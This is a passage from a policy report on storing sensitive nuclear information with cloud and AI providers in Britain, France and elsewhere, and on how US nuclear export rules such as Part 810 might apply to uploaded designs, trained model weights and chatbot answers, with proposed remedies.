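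The civil contracts give more detail about the data involved. A notice copied in Stotles' *Hardened Cloud Security for OS:SN* shows Sellafield, the site that stores Britain's civil plutonium, paying Microsoft £573,000 to bring its use of the public cloud into line with the nuclear regulator's rules for sensitive nuclear information. Britain classifies such information at the lowest of its three levels, but it could still help an intruder. The notice implies that Sellafield already handles some of this information in Microsoft's public cloud or wants to.

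American access to a British cloud would change less for warhead design than it might seem, though. The two countries have exchanged warhead information under a treaty since 1958. Lockheed Martin, an American arms company, led the group that ran AWE until the British government took it back in 2021. Britain's submarines carry missiles from a shared stock that the US Navy maintains in Georgia. The United States would learn more from files Britain has reason to withhold, such as an assessment of how long the deterrent could operate without American help.

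British ministers don't seem to have examined the legal risk very closely. In March 2026 the technology department said it had made no central assessment of what the CLOUD Act means for government data (Parallel Parliament, *Digital Service Providers*, 2026). A second answer on the same site shows that the minister in charge had not discussed the Act specifically with Microsoft, Amazon or Palantir. The defence ministry may have made its own assessment in secret. In June the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) called dependence on overseas providers "a weakness for adversaries to exploit". By October the government was reportedly looking for British alternatives to Palantir. Colbert (2026) calculated in *Revealed*, for The Nerve, that public bodies had spent or agreed to spend £992 million with the company since 2014.

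### France

France has had the same argument over power stations. In spring 2023 EDF, the state-owned operator of France's reactors, chose Amazon to handle data on spare parts. Philippe Gosselin, an opposition member of parliament, put the deal at €860 million and said it would entrust industrial secrets about 56 reactors to an American company. The industry minister, Roland Lescure, replied that it was only an experiment and would involve only data in a category called C1, which he did not define. He promised that the sensitive data Gosselin had described would go only to French companies. He also said that the newspaper behind the story was misinformed, but their exchange, in the Assemblée nationale's *Hébergement de données nucléaires sensibles*, does not settle whether the €860 million figure was right.

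Records of spare parts could show which components are scarce, how old they are and who makes them. That information would interest a competitor or a saboteur, though it wouldn't help anyone build a bomb. In *Données hétérogènes et intelligence économique*, a written question to the government, Latombe (2024) called it naive to treat such data as neutral. Parliament's term ended before he got an answer.

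EDF has since adopted a clearer policy. In November 2025 it said that its own data centres held nearly 80% of its data and that it would use two French "trusted clouds", Bleu and S3NS, for some of the rest (EDF (2025)). It will still put less sensitive data in public clouds. Both trusted clouds were seeking SecNumCloud, the highest French security qualification, which requires protection from non-European law. S3NS received it in December.

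French companies run these clouds on American technology. Orange and Capgemini set up Bleu, which uses Microsoft's software but has no physical connection to Microsoft's public cloud. Thales, a defence company whose largest shareholder is the French state, controls S3NS, where Google has an observer's seat without a vote or a veto. This arrangement makes it much harder for a US court to argue that Google controls the data, but S3NS still depends on Google's updates. If Washington forbade Google to supply them, S3NS could keep running for a while, but its security would get worse as people found new flaws. A Google executive told the inquiry that France's cybersecurity agency says no fully French cloud exists.

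For AI, EDF has chosen Mistral, the leading French developer. Under a five-year agreement signed in May 2026, Mistral will help EDF train conversational tools that can search the "technical memory" of the whole French reactor fleet. EDF keeps ownership of the data, which will stay in its own data centres or a sovereign cloud, and the tools will have nothing to do with reactor control systems (EDF (2026)).

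Mistral also has a military contract, according to a January headline on the page of ZDNet Korea's *英 국방부, 팔란티어와 4천700억 계약 체결…'실시간 AI 전장 체계' 구축* (2026). The agreement covers bodies linked to the French defence ministry, including the CEA, the atomic energy agency that designs France's warheads. No public evidence connects Mistral's models with warhead work.

France can therefore keep most of its nuclear data out of American hands, but doing so leaves it with fewer services to choose from. OVHcloud, a leading French provider, had revenue of about €1 billion in 2025, while Amazon's cloud business had $128 billion. Few countries have both a defence company able to run a large cloud and a serious AI developer.

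### China and Russia

China and Russia are less exposed to American warrants because their governments favour domestic providers for sensitive work. The world's eight largest cloud companies are all American or Chinese. But Russia's Rosatom, the state corporation that builds the country's reactors and warheads, has its own data centres, including one beside the Kalinin nuclear power plant.

There is very little public evidence about their weapons laboratories. It is not known which AI models they use, if any, or whether commercial companies help run their computers. China, at least, has not been fully self-sufficient in chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that China's main warhead institute had repeatedly obtained Intel and NVIDIA chips through resellers, despite having been on a US export blacklist since 1997.

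State-owned computers have risks too. In 2018 Russia arrested engineers at Sarov, its oldest weapons laboratory, for trying to mine bitcoin on a supercomputer that was supposed to stay off the internet.

If American AI speeds up weapons research as much as NNSA hopes, both countries could fall behind without any of their data leaking. That gap would come from the quality of their chips and models, so giving up foreign clouds would not narrow it.

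### Countries that buy reactors

Countries without nuclear weapons also use American clouds for defence. In December 2025 the Australian Department of Defence (2025) signed an agreement with Google for an air-gapped cloud. Australia plans to buy nuclear-powered submarines from the United States, so its networks may eventually hold sensitive reactor data. However, the announcement of the Google agreement does not mention submarines.

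Most such countries are more likely to face the problem when they buy a nuclear power station. The seller designs the plant, trains the first operators and often supplies the fuel. At Akkuyu, Turkey's first nuclear plant, the Russian company Rosatom is both builder and majority owner, so it presumably holds many of the design and operating records. Nobody publishes a list of where reactor customers' data is stored, so it is hard to tell how common this is or how often a cloud company is involved.

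Fuel and reactor contracts already create more dependence than a cloud contract is likely to. Fuel has to fit a reactor's core precisely, and a plant may run for 60 years. Ukraine loaded its first American-made test fuel into a Russian-designed reactor in 2005, yet it was still buying some of its fuel from Russia when Russia invaded in 2022. By comparison, the Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude. Airbus is moving 70 critical programs from Amazon to a French cloud, according to The Next Web's *Airbus is moving its most critical apps off AWS*. This suggests that even a large customer can leave if it has another provider to move to.

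However, data can make the older dependence harder to escape. A new fuel supplier needs to know how the core behaves and how earlier fuel performed in it. If the first supplier keeps those records on its own cloud, the customer may need that supplier's help to switch to another.

### Answers without the archive

The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises help with peaceful nuclear technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons. Article IV recognises their right to this technology and commits all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Governments have argued for decades about how much this obliges them to share, especially on enrichment.

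A government breaks its side of the treaty, the promise to use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes, by seeking a weapon. A leak from a company's server would not by itself put the government in breach, so Guerra and Khlaaf overstate the legal problem when they argue that giving AI models sensitive nuclear data jeopardises states' ability to keep that promise. AI seems more likely to affect the other half of the bargain, because a supplier can now sell the benefit of its information without sharing the information.

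Suppose a country with two reactors rents an AI maintenance assistant from the company that built them. When a pump starts to vibrate, the assistant compares the readings with faults at 50 other plants and recommends a repair. The operator fixes the pump sooner, but its engineers never see the other plants' records, and they lose the assistant if the contract ends. The supplier could install a copy of the model at the plant, but it might refuse for fear that someone would extract trade secrets from the weights.

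Such a country could not easily build an equivalent tool. A fleet of 56 reactors gains as much operating experience in one year as two reactors gain in 28. France is also creating a shared data system, described in EDF's *Data4NuclearX*, for the nearly 2,000 companies in its nuclear industry. The system could add suppliers' and builders' records to EDF's own.

American companies are also developing tools for building nuclear plants. The Nuclear Company, a start-up, is working with Palantir on software that tracks parts and gives building crews instant guidance, according to World Nuclear News' *Companies partner on AI platform to speed up nuclear deployments*. A foreign buyer whose plant was built with such software might get it sooner but learn less about how to build the next one.

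AI can also spread expertise. A small regulator with a dozen engineers could use a general-purpose model to search the thousands of licensing documents that the United States publishes, find problems with a similar reactor and ask the seller better questions. It could run an open-weight model on its own computers to avoid depending on a cloud provider. This works for public knowledge, but much less well for the operating records and failed experiments that companies keep private, which make the proprietary tools worth buying. Nobody has yet measured either effect.

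Keeping the archive from customers helps non-proliferation, because an operator that receives only advice on its pumps learns nothing about reprocessing or enrichment. Governments have long preferred to sell a country enriched uranium rather than help it build centrifuges, for similar reasons. Tools that reveal less to customers are safer, but they also make those customers more dependent on the supplier.

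### The inspectors' own records

The International Atomic Energy Agency holds confidential records on nearly every country's civil nuclear material. Its safeguards agreements require it to protect commercial and industrial secrets. If a state considers design information especially sensitive, inspectors can examine it on the state's premises without taking a copy. The Agency analyses states' declarations on an internal network separate from its ordinary office systems.

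There is no clear public evidence that the Agency has put confidential safeguards records in a commercial cloud, but it publishes few details of its computer systems. If the Agency used an American provider, its archives would formally have legal immunity. A government on bad terms with Washington might not trust that immunity, and might declare less or resist inspections.

Theft of these records has apparently already helped one state mislead inspectors, though no cloud company was involved. In 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported that Iran had obtained confidential Agency documents nearly two decades earlier, and that Iranian officials had used them to prepare cover stories for questions they expected from inspectors.

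## What do present rules require, and what would close the gaps?

Nuclear law already covers most of what happens when someone gives sensitive data to an AI company. It is much less clear how the law applies to any model trained on that data, or to the model's answers. Guerra and Khlaaf write that legislatures and nuclear regulators "have not addressed" whether present safeguards and export controls are adequate for generative AI. They are right that guidance is missing, but existing rules still apply to generative AI, and some of the penalties are severe.

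| Rules | Who may have the data | What the holder must do | Who checks | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, for Restricted Data | Cleared people whose jobs require it | Keep it on approved systems and report losses | Energy Department, including NNSA | Life in prison |
| Part 810, for export-controlled nuclear technology | Americans, and foreigners the rule authorises | Report exports, and for some get permission first | NNSA | Life in prison, if the exporter meant to harm the United States or help another country |
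| Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, for plant security information | People who have passed a background check and need it | Keep it off any network that outsiders can reach | The Commission | Fines and prison |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines | Buyers whose governments give assurances | Exporting governments get the assurances first | Each government | None of the Group's own |

### Restricted Data

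The Atomic Energy Act protects Restricted Data wherever it is stored, so moving a warhead file from a laboratory's disk to Amazon's doesn't change who may read it. Before a company can hold such files, the government checks it for foreign ownership and approves its buildings and computers. Each employee who can see the files in readable form needs a personal security clearance and a job that requires access to them.

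Enforcement is a bigger weakness than the law itself. NNSA polices its contractors' security, but it is also the customer for the Amazon cloud and wants it to speed up weapons work. NNSA can propose fines, but one like the $196,350 it sought over the Santa Barbara laboratory would be too small to matter to Amazon. Losing its clearances would hurt Amazon much more, but NNSA would probably hesitate to revoke them when the company runs the only cloud approved for its weapons data.

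It is harder to predict what the government could do about a public model that turned out to write Restricted Data on request. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They rely partly on a 1990s dispute over encryption software, in which an appeals court distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. They think courts would accept a licensing system for releasing dangerous models, but Congress would have to create it. Courts would be much more sceptical of an order to keep AI research secret, and the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

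### Export-controlled technology

Part 810 controls unclassified know-how about enriching uranium, making fuel, reprocessing, and the central parts of a reactor, such as its vessel and primary coolant system. It does not cover turbines or switchyards. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the rule covers commercial reactors because they produce plutonium as they run.

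Under this rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in Pittsburgh. Permanent US residents and refugees are exempt. If someone has several foreign citizenships, the department considers all of them, so an engineer who is both French and Iranian needs an individual ruling.

The Department of Energy (2026) lets American companies send ordinary reactor technology to 51 destinations, now including Thailand, without seeking approval first. Companies must report each export within 30 days of starting it, and the recipient must agree not to pass the technology to places off the list without the department's consent. For other countries, the Secretary of Energy must approve each case, with the State Department's agreement. Enrichment and reprocessing technology always needs this approval, even if it is going to a close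 ally.

The Department of Energy's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016) covers "electronic transfers" and sets no minimum amount below which the controls don't apply. A wilful violation can bring up to ten years in prison, a $10,000 fine, or both. A 2018 law also allows the department to impose civil fines. Neither the guidance nor the list of questions mentions cloud storage or AI.

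The Commerce Department, which controls exports of most other commercial technology, has been much more specific. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes three opinions the department issued from 2009 to 2014. The department decided that a cloud provider is not the exporter when a customer uses the provider's computers to create and download controlled technology, and that the provider doesn't need export licences for its own foreign IT staff. It also decided that letting customers use software online without downloading it is not an export of that software.

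In 2016 the Commerce Department added an exemption for encrypted files. Sending or storing unclassified technology is not an export if strong encryption protects it from end to end and the owner doesn't deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo. An export happens only when the owner gives a foreigner the key or some other means of access. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2019) added a similar exemption for military technology. But as Mondaq's *Nuclear Export Controls* explains, the Commerce rules do not apply to nuclear technology that the Energy Department controls, so a reactor company can't assume that it may store its designs abroad just because they are encrypted.

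### Plant security files and the suppliers' guidelines

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls guard routines, alarm layouts and similar details "Safeguards Information", a term unrelated to international safeguards. Staff may process it only on a computer or system with no connection to a network open to unauthorised people, and may email it only with encryption that the Commission accepts. A plant therefore can't put its guard plan into an ordinary commercial AI service, but it could run a model on its own isolated computer. President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the Commission's regulations in May 2025, so these rules may change.

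The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, including the United States, Russia and China, agree on guidelines for nuclear exports. Before a member approves a sale, it asks the buyer's government for assurances about peaceful use, international inspections, physical security and resale. Members scrutinize the know-how for making an item as closely as the item itself. But the guidelines are legally binding only through each country's own laws. Three separate US export regimes draw on them, according to Steptoe's *Critical US Export Controls for Civil Nuclear Power Projects*.

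The Group's definition of technical data includes drawings, formulae, "models" and instructions recorded on disk or tape. A government could apply that wording to a neural network's weights without changing it, though its drafters were surely not thinking of neural networks. Two governments could also read it differently, and because the Group decides by consensus, its members are unlikely to agree on one reading soon.

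### A reactor design in a commercial AI service

Suppose an engineer at an American reactor vendor uploads drawings of a primary coolant pump to a commercial AI service and asks for a summary. The servers are in Virginia, but the AI company's support staff are in France and India. In the Energy Department's examples, France is on the list of approved destinations but India is not.

| What happens | Result under Part 810 | Is the rule clear? |
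|---|---|---|
| Only US citizens handle the file, in Virginia | No export | Yes |
| The service keeps an encrypted copy abroad | No published exemption | No |
| A French engineer opens the saved conversation | Legal with a report and an agreement on onward transfer | Yes |
| An Indian engineer opens it | Illegal without the Secretary's approval | Yes |
| The Indian engineer could open it but never does | Possibly an export | No |
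| The company trains a model on it and sends the weights to India | Possibly an export | No |
| The model gives a customer in India the pump's dimensions | Probably an export, but by whom? | No |

Even the French case would probably break the rule, because general permission helps only companies that know they are exporting. The vendor doesn't know who opened the conversation, so it won't file a report, and it probably has no agreement about onward transfer.

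The AI company could be liable too. Part 810 covers anyone under US jurisdiction who takes part "directly or indirectly", along with the foreign subsidiaries they control. The Energy Department has published nothing like the Commerce opinions that protect cloud providers. An AI company that did not know a customer had uploaded a pump drawing would be unlikely to face a criminal conviction, because the prosecutor would have to prove a wilful violation, but it could still face civil fines.

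It is also unclear whether a foreigner who could open a file, but never does, has received it. In its published answers, the department applies the rule to a foreign employee who has "physical or electronic access" to reactor designs, which suggests that permission to open the file is enough. In another answer, it explains that employing a foreigner is an export only if the employer needs to transfer the technology. It is unclear which answer applies to a support engineer who has permission to open the designs but doesn't need them for the job.

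Copying the Commerce Department's encryption exemption into Part 810 would settle how the rule treats encrypted files in storage. It would not make it legal to upload a drawing to an AI service, because the service has to decrypt the drawing to use it.

The vendor could have used a service designed for such data. Microsoft (2019) offers its government cloud to customers with Part 810 obligations. In another post, Microsoft (2019) says it verifies that support staff who might see customer data there are "US persons", and that a customer can approve access requests and keep a log of them. These controls address the case of the Indian engineer, but they may not cover a foreign engineer who writes commands for an American to enter, as Microsoft's China-based engineers did for the Pentagon.

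### Where weights and answers fit badly

The rules are easier to apply to a specialised model. The Energy Department counts "the use of computer codes" as controlled assistance, so an American company that rents a reactor-design model to a foreign utility is probably exporting technology, even if the model's weights stay in the United States.

A general chatbot whose training data included one pump drawing is a harder case. Because Part 810 sets no minimum amount of controlled data, a strict reading would make the whole model export-controlled, and the company would need approval before an engineer in India could use it. A loose reading would ignore the drawing because it is a tiny part of the training data, and a company could then export designs by mixing them with enough other text. Neither result is sensible, so the department could instead ask whether testers can get controlled details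 out of the model with realistic effort, though they would have to repeat the tests for every new version.

A chatbot's answers could fall under the rule even if the model has seen only public documents. The rule exempts published information, but the department warns that an interpretation or analysis of it may need authorisation if the analysis itself isn't public. That makes sense for a consultant who sells expert advice abroad, but taken literally, it could also apply to a chatbot that reads published American licensing files and writes a new analysis of a coolant system for an engineer in India. The department isn't known to have applied the rule this way, and doing so would restrict many harmless conversations.

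### New rules in 2026

New American rules mainly cover people, chips and the Pentagon rather than nuclear data inside models. The Department of Energy's *DOE O 142.3C* (2026), issued in March, sets conditions for foreigners' access to the department's sites and information. Contracts that involve such access must include these conditions, so the order could apply to a cloud provider's foreign support staff. Neither the department nor the International Atomic Energy Agency is publicly known to have issued guidance in 2026 on how nuclear rules apply to a model's trained weights.

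In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, and in March the bill was before a Senate committee. It would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' use of American technology over a network. According to Latham & Watkins, its sponsors mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced AI chips, though the Senate version also mentions training models that could help design weapons of mass destruction. The act would strengthen Commerce's powers, so it wouldn't settle what counts as an export under Part 810.

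The Commerce Department had already tried to control some model weights directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covered certain advanced models whose developers do not publish the weights, but the department announced four months later that it would withdraw the rule. The rule selected models by the amount of computing used to train them, so it would not have covered a small model trained on centrifuge records.

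MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the committee's version of the defence authorisation law for fiscal 2027 would set up a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The programme would cover the Defense Department's AI systems, which could include those that handle force locations, but not the Energy Department's weapons laboratories. Congress had not agreed on the law by 17 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). In Defense Daily's *Kaine*, a senior senator expected Congress to settle it together with defence spending.

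### What could close the gaps?

Some of the remedies below are already normal practice somewhere, while others have no public sponsor for nuclear data.

| Remedy | Power or risk it removes | Main cost | Who supports or uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government custody of weights | A company leaving with a model that contains secrets | The company can't easily repair the model | Los Alamos, which runs its own copy of o3 |
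| Customer-held keys | A provider reading stored files | A lost key makes the archive unreadable | Commerce Department, through its exemption |
| Ban on training with customer data | Secrets in a shared model | Slower improvement | Many business customers |
| Interchangeable suppliers | Lock-in | Paying twice, and trusting two companies | Pentagon, since its dispute with Anthropic |
| Guaranteed service in a crisis | A sudden shutdown | Higher prices, and less freedom for the company to refuse | No public sponsor for nuclear data |
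| Incident reporting | Hidden breaches | Reports that could guide an attacker | House committee; CSIS favours sharing information about threats |
| Outside inspection | Reliance on the word of NNSA and the company | More people who know the system's weaknesses | No public sponsor for the weapons cloud |
| Government-built models | Dependence on an AI company | Billions of dollars, and perhaps a worse model | NNSA |
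| Agreements not to attack | Bombing or sabotage | Limits on one's own operations | India and Pakistan, for nuclear sites |

**Weights and training.** Government custody of weights would probably bring the most benefit for the least burden. NNSA could require that any weights trained on Restricted Data, including partial copies and small adjustments, belong to the government and stay on its computers. The contract clause for Genesis research awards only requires the parties to agree on who owns the weights. Companies would lose little, because they could not lawfully put such weights into a commercial product anyway. The drawback for NNSA would come later, when a model malfunctioned and the company's best engineers had no clearance to examine it.

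A ban on training makes more sense for civil data than for the weapons laboratories, which want trained models. It should also cover the company's misuse filters, since they too can memorise text. A customer could check whether the company was keeping its promise by planting invented facts in its files and later asking the company's models about them. Suppose a reactor vendor plants 50 false part numbers, and a model trained on the files has an independent 5% chance of revealing each one. The chance that at least one appears is

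1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

Finding no trace of the imaginary parts in the company's released models would not prove that it had kept its promise, because it might have trained a model it hadn't released. The vendor would also have to make sure that nobody ordered those parts.

If the government built its own models, it would no longer need an AI company's permission or updates, but the cost could be very high. The administration asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in its 2027 defence budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, and building a good model takes more than computers. The laboratories could save money by further training an open-weight model on their own machines. They would then depend less on its developer but might inherit flaws they couldn't detect.

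For ordinary reactor designs, the Energy Department could adopt Commerce's encryption exemption to encourage customers to hold their own keys. It should be much more careful with enrichment files, because an exemption would let companies store encrypted copies in most of the world, where spies could collect them to decrypt later. Commerce accepts encryption that meets a federal standard from 2001 or its successors. Given the weaknesses that AI models found in 2026, an exemption for nuclear technology should require post-quantum methods wherever a file's protection depends on a vulnerable algorithm.

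**Service in a crisis.** A provider should have to give at least enough notice for the customer to replace it, including the time needed to approve another provider and then to move and test the files. If approval took six months and moving and testing took another six, Amazon would have to promise a year's service after either side ended the contract.

Such a promise would also oblige a company to keep supporting a weapons programme after deciding that the work was wrong, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants companies to be able to refuse. It might be more acceptable if it covered only access to existing files and essential repairs, not new models or new kinds of work. However, a contract could not guarantee service if the data centre were bombed.

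A second supplier would reduce the notice NNSA needs. To limit the extra exposure, NNSA could have the second supplier keep an approved but idle cloud with encrypted copies of the files, and release the keys only if the main provider failed. Congress may also make switching suppliers a little easier. Field (2026) reports in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that both chambers' defence bills would by default give the government "government purpose rights", which generally let it share a contractor's technical data with other companies working for it. The Senate version is narrower, and companies' clouds would still differ under either bill.

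**Reporting and inspection.** Part 810 already calls for companies to disclose a violation within 30 days, but the 30 days start only when they become aware of it. A reporting rule is therefore much more useful if customers can read detailed logs themselves, as the State Department did in the 2023 Microsoft breach.

CSIS wants Congress to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats. It also wants the government to treat leading AI companies as critical infrastructure, so that they get more intelligence about attackers and faster help after a breach. For a planned scientific cloud, CSIS recommends keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. The Amazon weapons cloud is a separate system, but it fits badly with that advice if Amazon's buildings are outside the laboratories.

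The Government Accountability Office could send cleared inspectors to the weapons cloud and publish basic facts about who can read the files and how well NNSA could manage without Amazon, while keeping the technical details secret. International inspectors would be unsuitable because showing them warhead designs would spread weapons knowledge.

**Agreements between rivals.** India and Pakistan signed an agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, even after periods of fighting. The United States, China and Russia could make a similar promise about computers that store nuclear weapons data. Such a promise would work better against bombing and sabotage than against spying, because spying is much harder to detect and no nuclear power is likely to give it up. Each country would have to say which buildings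 it wanted protected and keep other military work out of them, since a rival would not agree to spare a data centre that was also used to choose targets for drones.
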